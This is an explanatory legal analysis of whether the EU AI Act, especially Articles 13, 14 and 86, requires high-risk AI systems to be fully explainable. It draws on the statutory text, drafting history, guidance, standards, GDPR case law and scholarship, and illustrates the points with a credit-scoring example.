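# Does the EU AI Act require high-risk AI to be fully explainable?

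## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It works much like EU product safety law, in that the greater the risk a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, the more its maker has to do before selling it. The Act prohibits a few practices. It allows high-risk AI systems only if they meet requirements on data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The transparency requirement is in Article 13.

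People often say that Article 13 allows a high-risk system onto the market only if someone can fully explain its inner workings. Taken literally, this would require full explainability, meaning that people can trace and understand how the model itself produces each output. But people use the sentence to make at least three different claims, which differ greatly in what they would cost a company.

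### Three claims in one sentence

Take a bank that scores loan applicants with a large neural network, which it bought from a software company.

The strictest version of the claim is that the Act bars black-box models from high-risk uses. A model is a black box if people cannot work out, by inspecting it, how it turns an input into an output. Large neural networks are the standard example. Under such a ban, the bank would have to drop its network and go back to something like a points-based scorecard.

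Under a milder version, the network could stay, but every high-risk system would have to include a method from explainable AI (XAI), the field of research on building readable models and developing tools to explain unreadable ones. Under this XAI mandate, each credit score would come with an explanation, such as a list of the factors that raised or lowered it.

The weakest version is about the bank's staff more than the model. The loan officer must be able to understand what a score means, how far to rely on it and what to do with it. The software company can choose how to make that possible.

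These claims describe different requirements, and the bank could meet one without meeting another. Its staff might understand their scores well with a good manual and no XAI tool. They might also have an XAI tool and misread its charts, in which case the bank would satisfy an XAI mandate even though its loan officers didn't understand the scores. So evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, and each needs its own check against the text of the Act, its drafting history, official guidance, case law and scholarship.

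### Who owes what to whom, and from when

The Act gives "high-risk" a narrow legal meaning. Under its classification rules, which the European Commission reproduces online in *Article 6*, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. First, a system qualifies if it is a product under the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must pass a third-party conformity assessment. Many medical devices fall in this group. Second, a system qualifies, whatever technology it uses, if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, education and employment. The listed uses include ranking job candidates, as the European Commission's *Employment* page shows, and evaluating people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope noted in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

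A provider may treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document that assessment, and the exception does not apply to systems that profile people. Credit scoring profiles people, so the bank's network remains high-risk.

The Act divides duties between two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. It defines the deployer as whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional capacity. In the example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but the bank could become a provider itself if it put its own name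 on the system or substantially modified it. The loan applicant is an affected person, meaning someone the deployer makes a decision about with the system's help.

Article 13 governs the information that providers give deployers, mainly through the instructions for use, which the provider must supply with the system. It gives the applicant no direct right to information. Article 86 gives some affected persons a right to an explanation from the deployer, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

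The high-risk rules do not apply yet. For Annex III systems the Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, pushed the dates back:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

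The reason, according to the recitals, is that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them.

The amendment also narrowed the product route somewhat. It moved machinery to a separate regime under the machinery regulation. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, a component that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

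The rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A private bank already using a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 13 indefinitely if it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

No authority has therefore had the chance to penalise a provider for breaching Article 13, so any description of what it requires is based on the text and commentary on it. Article 13 is not among the "transparency rules" that the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists as in application, with enforcement, since 2 August 2026. Those rules are in Article 50, which deals with matters such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

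### Why publishing a neural network does not explain it

It would be natural to think that a company could make its model understandable by publishing it. For some models that is true. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If *p* is the probability that an applicant defaults, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

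where the *x*'s are facts about the applicant and the *w*'s are the weights. Suppose the weight on missed payments is 0.4. One more missed payment then multiplies the odds of default by about 1.5, and it does so for every applicant. Whoever has the list of weights can read the bank's policy off it.

A neural network stacks many steps of this kind. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero. A very small network, with twenty inputs, two inner layers of a hundred units each and a single output, already has 12,301 parameters. Because of the nonlinear steps, a weight may matter a lot for one applicant and not at all for another, depending on which units are at zero. The effect of one more missed payment therefore depends on everything else in the application. A training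 procedure adjusted the parameters until the predictions fitted past data, and nobody chose them to represent reasons.

Anyone with the published file can recompute any score exactly, but the file doesn't give them a description of the model shorter than the model itself. Schnurr (2025) likewise writes in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* that the values of a large language model's billions of parameters specify it completely but do little to help a human understand the model or its outputs.

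### Three ways to help the person who relies on the output

One way to avoid the problem is to use an intrinsically interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly. Logistic regressions and small decision trees are the usual examples. Schnurr reports a three-step scale of readability from a 2020 survey of XAI by Arrieta and colleagues. At the lowest step, a person can understand how the model gets from input to output. At the middle step, a person can understand every part of the model without further tools. At the top, a person can hold the whole model in mind and work through it. A decision tree with five questions reaches the top step, but one with two thousand branches does not. A law requiring full explainability would have to specify a step on this scale.

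Simpler models are usually less accurate. Schnurr considers this trade-off real in general, but notes that some researchers dispute it and that it depends on the data. On tabular data, such as loan applications, specialised interpretable models can come fairly close to the accuracy of the best black boxes. Matching them is much harder on text and video. A ban on black boxes would therefore hurt some high-risk uses far more than others, and credit scoring would probably be among the less affected.

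Another remedy is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate method. LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods, and in principle both work on any model, since they rely only on feeding it inputs and recording its outputs.

LIME explains one output at a time. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the black-box model on all of them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, showing which inputs affect the score for files similar to this applicant's.

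SHAP starts from the average prediction and divides the gap between that average and the applicant's own prediction among the inputs. As Günther and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, the prediction for a person *x* is

*f*(*x*) = average prediction + Φ₁(*x*) + … + Φₙ(*x*)

with one contribution Φ for each input. To find the contribution of, say, income, SHAP compares the model's average prediction when income is fixed at the applicant's value with its average prediction when income varies. It makes this comparison for different combinations of the other inputs and takes a weighted average of the differences. (The weighting comes from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a joint payoff among players.) Imagine that the bank's model predicts default for 10% of applicants on average and gives one applicant a 35% risk. SHAP might attribute 15 of the extra 25 points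 to missed payments and 12 to a short employment history, and take 2 off for income.

Another post-hoc method, the counterfactual explanation, describes a similar case that would have come out differently. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant with $4,000 in a current account that $14,000 would have been enough. All these methods describe the model from outside, and how faithfully they do so is disputed. Their results also need interpreting. In the same paper, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and SHAP gives a 43-year-old patient's age a value of −0.22. This means that age contributes −0.22 to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. It does not mean that the model would predict a higher risk if the same patient were ten years older, though a busy doctor could easily read it that way.

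The remaining option is documentation, which describes what the system is for, how well it works and where it fails, without examining the model's inner workings. Machine learning already has a common format for this, the model card, which lists a model's intended uses, known limitations, training data, test methods and results. Schnurr notes that these cards usually cover only the model, and would need to cover the whole system, including any processing between the model's raw output and what the user sees. The doctor might learn from good documentation that the developers tested the system on hospital patients over 40, that it misses one case in twelve, and that it does worse on women. This would help the doctor decide whether to believe a flag, but wouldn't explain why the system flagged a particular patient.

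### Three words without agreed meanings

Arguments about Article 13 tend to turn on the words "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", and researchers have no settled definitions for them. Schnurr sets out two influential attempts, one by the US standards agency NIST and one in the survey by Arrieta and colleagues:

| Term | NIST | Arrieta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened in the system; how much information people who interact with it can get about it and its outputs | The model is understandable by itself |
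| Explainability | How the system reached a decision | The details and reasons a model gives to make its functioning clear to a given audience |
| Interpretability | Why the system reached a decision, and what that means for the user in context | The ability to explain something, or give its meaning, in terms a human can understand |

The disagreement affects which systems count as transparent. Suppose the bank's neural network comes with excellent documentation. It could count as highly transparent by NIST's definition, since plenty of information about it is available, but it is not transparent at all by the definition of Arrieta and colleagues, because nobody can understand the network by itself. Even a careful author can use one phrase in two senses. Schnurr's paper uses "algorithmic transparency" at one point to mean disclosing a model's parameters, which helps people very little, and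 some pages later to mean a person's ability to understand how the model arrives at its outputs.

Schnurr proposes applying Article 13 by separating two levels of interpretability. In the broad sense, interpretability means understanding how a system works in general, including what type of model it uses, how the developers trained it, and what it tends to do well and badly. In the narrow sense, it means understanding why the system produced a particular output. Documentation mostly supports the broad sense, while intrinsically interpretable models and post-hoc explanations support the narrow one.

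This matters for the law because Article 13, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires enough transparency for deployers to "interpret" an output but does not define the verb. A reader using the vocabulary of Arrieta and colleagues may well read this as a rule about what kind of model a provider can use, while a reader using NIST's would read it as a rule about information.

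## What the text of the law requires

The claim about explainability depends mostly on the first of Article 13's three paragraphs. In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that it is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret" its output and put that output to appropriate use. Because this is a rule about design, the provider has to comply before the first sale. The deployer's staff must be able to make sense of the system's operation.

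Article 13(1) requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, enough to help the provider and the deployer meet their obligations under Section 3 of the same chapter. For a bank that uses a neural network for credit scoring, those obligations are mainly in Article 26. The bank has to follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it performs, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. To do this, the bank needs to know what the scores mean and when they tend to be wrong, but not how the network computes them.

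Article 13 does not require anyone to be able to trace the model's reasoning. It uses the verb "explain" once and never uses "explainable" or "black box". The verb "interpret" appears again in paragraph 3, which refers to interpreting logs, the records that a system automatically keeps of its activity. Interpreting a log means making sense of its entries, which doesn't involve examining how the model works internally. This is only modest evidence against a requirement of full explainability, because a word can change its meaning within one statute.

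### What the instructions must contain

Paragraph 2 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Paragraph 3 sets their minimum contents:

| Point | What the instructions must give | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The provider's identity and contact details | None |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | None |
| (b)(ii) | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | None |
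| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
| (b)(iv) | The system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" |
| (b)(v) | Performance for specific persons or groups | "when appropriate" |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the data sets | "when appropriate" |
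| (b)(vii) | Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "where applicable" |
| (c) | Changes to the system that the provider planned in advance | "if any" |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | None |
| (e) | Hardware needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | None |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret the logs | "where relevant" |

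A good model card would cover much of this, though Schnurr thinks providers would usually have to add information on risks and on performance for particular groups. He also points out that Article 13 does not specify how detailed the information must be, and that deployers receive only part of what the provider must document for the authorities. Summarising the information makes it easier to read and can protect trade secrets.

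Point (b)(iv) is the only place where Article 13 mentions explaining an output. It probably requires the provider only to describe an explanation feature if the system has one, not to build one into every high-risk system. The point is part of a list of what the instructions must contain, and it begins with "where applicable". Point (c) similarly covers changes planned in advance, "if any", and nobody reads it as requiring every provider to plan changes. When the Act does require every system to have a feature, it does so in a separate article. Article 12, for instance, requires systems to keep logs, while point (f) only requires the instructions to describe how the logging works. No article requires every system to have an explanation feature.

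An explanation feature may be "applicable" whenever people can't interpret the model's outputs without one, as a supporter of the mandate might argue. In that case, the duty to build the feature comes from paragraph 1, and point (b)(iv) adds nothing to it.

Paragraph 1 does not contain the qualifier "where applicable", which appears in point (b)(vii) of paragraph 3. A provider whose customers cannot interpret the output is therefore in breach of paragraph 1, even if a loose reading of point (b)(vii) would let it leave out guidance on interpreting outputs. The phrase "where applicable" probably matters only when there is nothing to add, for instance because the rest of the instructions already make the output's meaning plain.

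Point (d) has no qualifier. It covers the technical measures "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs, which seems to assume that there are some. They need not be XAI tools, since a screen that shows each score with its margin of error would also be a technical measure. Schnurr suggests that telling people how uncertain a model is may sometimes reduce risk more effectively than explaining its output.

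### More than paperwork

A provider cannot satisfy Article 13 just by writing a good manual. Suppose the bank's network is so unstable that a score of 0.62 corresponds to a 20% default rate in spring and a 70% rate in autumn. The loan officer could not interpret that score with any manual, so the provider would have to fix the system.

People may be unable to use some systems' output properly without reasons for the individual case. A tool that flags a medical scan as suspicious without marking where might be an example. Here "sufficiently transparent" could well require an explanation feature or a simpler model. The standard may also rise over time, since the European Commission's *Article 8* requires providers to take account of the acknowledged state of the art when they meet these requirements. So although the Act contains no general XAI mandate, a particular system may need XAI to comply.

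artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* requires providers to make their systems comply with Section 2 of the chapter, which contains Article 13. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* sets the maximum fine for breaching that duty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and since the 2026 amendment also for "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Such a company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000.

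Some high-risk systems do not have to meet Article 13. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to AI in the products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, and Article 13 is not among them. For products in Section A, a new clause allows the Commission to limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

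### Overseers, authorities and deployers

Article 14, on human oversight, also binds the provider, but it is meant to help the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider must also enable them to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

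Article 14 requires that people interpret the output correctly, and gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account. This is the nearest the binding text comes to naming XAI. It is not clear whether "available" means available in this system or anywhere on the market. If it means the market, a provider that ignored a well-tested tool would need to justify that choice. The provider can meet its oversight duty by building measures into the system "when technically feasible", by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

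The technical documentation deals more closely with the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, it must allow authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that carry out third-party assessments, to check whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design decisions and the reasons for them, the objective that the system optimises, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to help them interpret outputs. A company that sells an opaque network must therefore consider whether its customers need an explanation tool and record its assessment.

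*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) goes further and takes Article 11 and Annex IV to require explanations that cover the model's full rationale. The phrase "general logic" hardly supports that reading. A provider could give the general logic of the bank's network by describing its type, inputs, training and objective, without explaining any individual score. Even on the paper's reading, the provider would have to give this explanation only to an authority, and neither the bank nor the applicant would normally see it.

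The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. Its first paragraph requires the bank to follow the system's instructions for use, so a sentence in the software company's manual such as "a person must review these cases" binds the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, it must use the information it received under Article 13. A bank can meet its duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law. None of these duties requires the bank to understand the network's computations.

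The wording closest to the popular claim is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps people interpret the articles but creates no duties of its own. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* calls for high-risk systems that let deployers "understand how the AI system works", assess what it can do, and recognise its strong and weak points. It adds that the instructions for use should include illustrative examples where appropriate. Deployers can get that kind of understanding from documentation, although the quoted phrase alone could be read as calling for full explainability. This understanding corresponds to interpretability in Schnurr's broad sense.

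### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only provision here that gives the affected person a right. It applies when a deployer has based a decision on output from a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision need not be fully automated, so a refusal by a loan officer who relied on a score can qualify.

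The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices. It also excludes systems listed in point 2 of Annex III, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. EU or national law can make further exceptions. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit the article's practical effect, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains an equivalent right.

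It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The later start dates for high-risk systems cover only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk don't start until December 2027.

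A person who meets the conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Commentators disagree about the scope of this right. Schnurr, in a footnote, reads it as covering the system's role, not an explanation of its output. Sovrano and colleagues read it as requiring an explanation of the individual case that accurately reflects the factors behind the model's output. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues from the right's purpose that the information must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

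Schnurr's reading is hard to reconcile with the second half of the phrase, since the main elements of a decision are different from the system's role in it. But the decision is the deployer's, and this part of the wording does not mention the model's output. How much the bank must explain therefore seems to depend on how much it relied on the score. If the officer weighed the score against other evidence, the main elements are the officer's reasons. If the officer just followed the score, "your score was too high" would hardly be a meaningful explanation, and the bank would probably have to give the main factors behind the score. Even Sovrano and colleagues, who read the Act as requiring a good deal of explanation, do not think Article 86 requires the model's full rationale.

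Article 86 is also not on the list of provisions that carry the €15 million fine. Each member state decides the penalties for ignoring a request for an explanation.

### A loan application with a score of 0.62

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The bank's neural network gives a self-employed electrician a default score of 0.62. According to the instructions for use, 620 of 2,000 past applicants with scores between 0.60 and 0.65 defaulted within two years, or 31%. Without that information, an untrained loan officer might take the score to mean a 62% chance of default. The score is higher than the real rate because the software company trained the network on a sample with extra defaulters, a common technique when defaults are rare.

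The instructions also warn that the system is less accurate for self-employed applicants. Of the 150 in this score range in the test data, 27 (18%) defaulted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 25%. The instructions therefore require a person to review every self-employed applicant who scores above 0.50.

The bank's policy is to refuse loans when the risk of default is above 20%. The officer can now see that the general figure of 31% would mean a refusal, that the figure for self-employed applicants is too uncertain to decide the case, and that the score should not decide it alone. The officer therefore asks for two years of tax returns. The officer has interpreted the output and used it appropriately without any explanation of how the network works.

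The officer can't tell which entries in the file raised the score or how they interacted. A missed payment by someone else with the same name might have raised it. The network may also have learned to use the applicant's postcode as a stand-in for ethnic origin, and error rates by type of employment would not reveal this.

A SHAP list would help with some of this. Suppose the average score is 0.20, and SHAP attributes the difference of 0.42 to missed payments (+0.22), a short trading history (+0.15), card debt (+0.09) and income (−0.04). The officer would know to check the missed payments first, and could have the score recalculated if the record was wrong. If the software company built SHAP into the product, point (b)(iv) would require it to describe the feature in the instructions.

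The list would not show what score the electrician would get after another year in business or prove that missed payments cause defaults. It might also mislead. Günther and colleagues point out that SHAP values can be unstable and uninformative when the model is complex, and the officer can't tell from the list whether these values are. Schnurr cites research finding that people are more likely to follow explanations that confirm what they already believe, so an officer who distrusts the self-employed may accept the +0.15 without question.

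Suppose the tax returns show that the electrician's income fell by a third last year, and the officer refuses the loan. The electrician believes the refusal was discriminatory and invokes Article 86. The bank has to explain that a scoring system rated the application, that the score led to a review, and that an officer made the decision. It also has to give the main elements of the decision, which here are the fall in income and the existing card debt. The bank can do this without examining the network's internal workings, and it does not have to provide the electrician with the weights or a trace of the calculation.

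If the officer had skipped the review and refused the loan because of the score, the bank would have breached its duty to follow the instructions. On the broader reading of Article 86, it would also have to say what drove the score. It might give a counterfactual, such as that the electrician would have got the loan with €10,000 more in savings. Günther and colleagues show that with a complex model there is no guarantee that €15,000 more would also be enough, or that the advice would still hold in two years, though the electrician would naturally assume both. They propose adding an "explanation card" that states which changes would leave the advice valid and which might not.

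The bank needs the software company's help to give such reasons, but Article 13 doesn't clearly entitle it to that help. Article 13(1) ties the degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A bank that wants to explain its scores to refused applicants would be wise to require that help in the purchase contract.

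## What the drafting history, officials, courts and scholars say

The central sentence of Article 13 has hardly changed since the Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal, which Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) quote in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The final text replaces "users" with "deployers". Between the two versions, the European Parliament adopted amendments on 14 June 2023 that would have made the article much stricter.

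| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of transparency under Article 13(1) | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Providers and users can reasonably understand how the system functions | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| Technical means of making outputs interpretable | None prescribed | All available means, according to the state of the art | None prescribed |
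| Explaining decisions to affected persons | Not mentioned | Users must know enough about the system to do so | Not in Article 13; separate right in Article 86 |
| What overseers must understand under Article 14 | Capacities and limitations, "fully" | Relevant capacities and limitations, "sufficiently" | Relevant capacities and limitations, "properly" |

Parliament's version came close to an XAI mandate. The software company would have had to use every technical means available under the state of the art to make its credit scores interpretable. The bank's staff would have had to know enough about the system to explain its decisions to applicants. Parliament's Article 13 and its new right to an explanation referred to each other, expressly linking what the provider tells the bank to what the bank tells the applicant.

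Even so, Parliament did not ask for full explainability. It wanted users to know "generally" how the system works and what data it processes, and a good manual can provide that information.

Most of this disappeared in negotiations with the Council, which represents member state governments. The final Article 13 omits the clauses on technical means and on explaining decisions. The right to an explanation survived as Article 86, but without the reference to Article 13. Parliament had also wanted applicants to receive the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data. Article 86 instead refers to "main elements" and leaves out the input data.

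One of Parliament's smaller additions would have required the instructions for use to state the degree to which a system can explain its decisions. It seems to have survived in a different form as point (b)(iv) of the final list, which covers a system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Asking providers to state a degree implies that it may be low or zero, which supports reading point (b)(iv) as a duty to describe an explanation feature rather than to build one.

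The dropped clauses are decent evidence that the Act contains no general mandate for explainable AI, but they don't show that Article 13 can never require an explanation tool. The legislators considered something like such a mandate and adopted a text without it, so anyone who reads one into Article 13 has to explain why it was dropped. The evidence is limited because the negotiators met behind closed doors and published no reasons. They may have rejected the idea, found the wording too vague, or thought that Articles 14 and 86 already covered the matter. The Court of Justice also looks first at a law's wording, context and purpose, and uses drafting history mainly as support.

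The changes to Article 14 also suggest that the Act does not require full explainability. The proposal required that overseers be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) calls this an impossible task for black-box models. The final text drops "fully". If the word had stayed, there would be a reasonable argument that Article 14 bans such models from high-risk uses. The proposal also required providers to take account "in particular" of the interpretation tools available, while the final text mentions those tools only as an example.

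### Guidance that has yet to arrive

The Commission has a legal duty to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to deployers' obligations in Article 26, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. The amendment also set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for new guidelines on the overlap with product law, but the guidelines on the requirements themselves have no deadline.

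In September 2025 the Commission's AI Office told member states that it would cover classification and obligations in separate documents (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*). The Commission's plans for 2026 included guidelines on the high-risk requirements (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). On 19 May 2026 it published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which help a company work out whether Article 13 applies to its system but do not explain what the article requires. In late November the Commission was consulting on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but the guidelines on the requirements had apparently still not appeared.

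In July 2026, the Commission adopted its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, but these cover only the disclosure rules in Article 50, not the transparency requirements in Article 13.

The Commission's general web page on the law, *AI Act*, gives as one reason for the Act that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so an unfairly rejected job applicant may struggle to prove that the rejection was unfair. The Act is meant to reduce this problem, but that doesn't mean it removes every system with the problem from the market.

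European standards may matter more than guidelines in practice. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a provider that shows compliance in another way bears the risk of misreading the law.

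The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one finished standard, on quality management, and describes the others as still in development. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to AI itself, because systems can behave randomly and depend heavily on their data, and methods for evaluating them are immature.

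The standards bodies have also reorganised the work on transparency. When Spain's AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) published interim guidance on human oversight, it referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and oversight. There are now separate parts:

| Draft | Subject | Status or scope |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted for public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector |
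| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |

CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency part as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. DIN, the German standards body, sells the oversight draft (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) from €105.20, so the detailed requirements are not freely available for public debate. The transparency standard covers every sector, so it will probably be hard to specify in it when a particular use needs an explanation tool. Schnurr had recommended separate guidance for each area of risk for that purpose.

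Gyevnar and colleagues also worry that industry's strong influence in standards bodies may lead those bodies to favour transparency that proves compliance over transparency that helps users. A provider could then meet the standard with thorough paperwork and still leave the loan officer puzzled.

### What the Court of Justice has required under the GDPR

Courts have not enforced Article 13 because it does not yet apply. The closest judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, in which the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

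A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. When the customer asked how the agency had reached that result, the agency cited trade secrecy.

The Court held that the person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to obtain the specific result, such as a credit profile. An algorithm or other complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step in the calculation, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that telling the person how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs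 the competing interests.

So the agency would not have met the Court's test simply by handing over even a complete trace of the model's calculation, which is what full explainability is supposed to provide. A counterfactual might pass, and a company can produce one for a black-box model. The ruling therefore doesn't ban black-box models, but it puts pressure on anyone who makes automated decisions to be able to explain individual results.

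That GDPR duty is separate from Article 13 of the AI Act. It falls on the organisation that controls the personal data, and the person concerned invokes it after a decision has been made. Article 13 binds the provider before the system is sold, and it benefits the deployer. The GDPR right also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, though the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

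In the running example, if the loan officer really weighs the tax returns, this part of the GDPR doesn't apply to the decision. If the officer merely follows the score, the electrician can probably demand an explanation under the GDPR, and the bank will need one whatever Article 13 of the AI Act means.

### Scholars for and against an explainability duty

Most of the scholarly argument is about the 2021 proposal, so it has to be checked against the final text. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) argue in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the Act neither requires explainable AI (XAI) nor bans black-box systems. They read it as addressing opacity through transparency, including documentation, and through human oversight. Commission staff co-wrote the paper, so it is well informed about the proposal but not neutral towards it.

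They illustrate the argument with AI-based exam proctoring, in which software monitors students for signs of cheating. The final Act lists this use as high-risk. Their approach could plausibly work there. An invigilator who knows that the software often mistakes looking down at notes for cheating, and can replay the recording, can judge a flag without knowing how the network produced it. Documentation would help much less if the software gave only a suspicion score for a three-hour exam, with no indication of when anything happened.

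Their conclusion still holds after the changes to Articles 13 and 14, because the legislators kept the main sentence and softened the oversight duties. But the proposal did not include Article 86's right to an explanation, so an argument based on the proposal cannot settle what a deployer owes an affected person.

Bordt and colleagues argue more tentatively that there is "arguably" no explainability obligation for high-risk systems, because the proposal required enough transparency to interpret an output, but not a way to trace how the system processed the data. They relied partly on a recital that called for only "a certain degree" of transparency. The final recital omits that phrase, which slightly weakens their argument, but Article 13 still refers to an "appropriate type and degree". They also thought the proposal left open what interpretability requires technically, and the final text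 has not resolved this.

Schnurr reaches a similar view about the final Act. Schnurr argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can generally satisfy the duty to make outputs interpretable, because it helps people infer why the system produced a given output. Interpretable models or post-hoc explanations become necessary where nothing else can reduce the risk. The project behind the paper received support or input from Amazon, Booking.com, Microsoft, Mozilla and Tata Consultancy Services, as well as the Belgian and Greek communications regulators. The paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Some of these companies sell AI systems and would save money if documentation were enough. Schnurr also cites the paper by Panigutti and colleagues in support, so the agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation.

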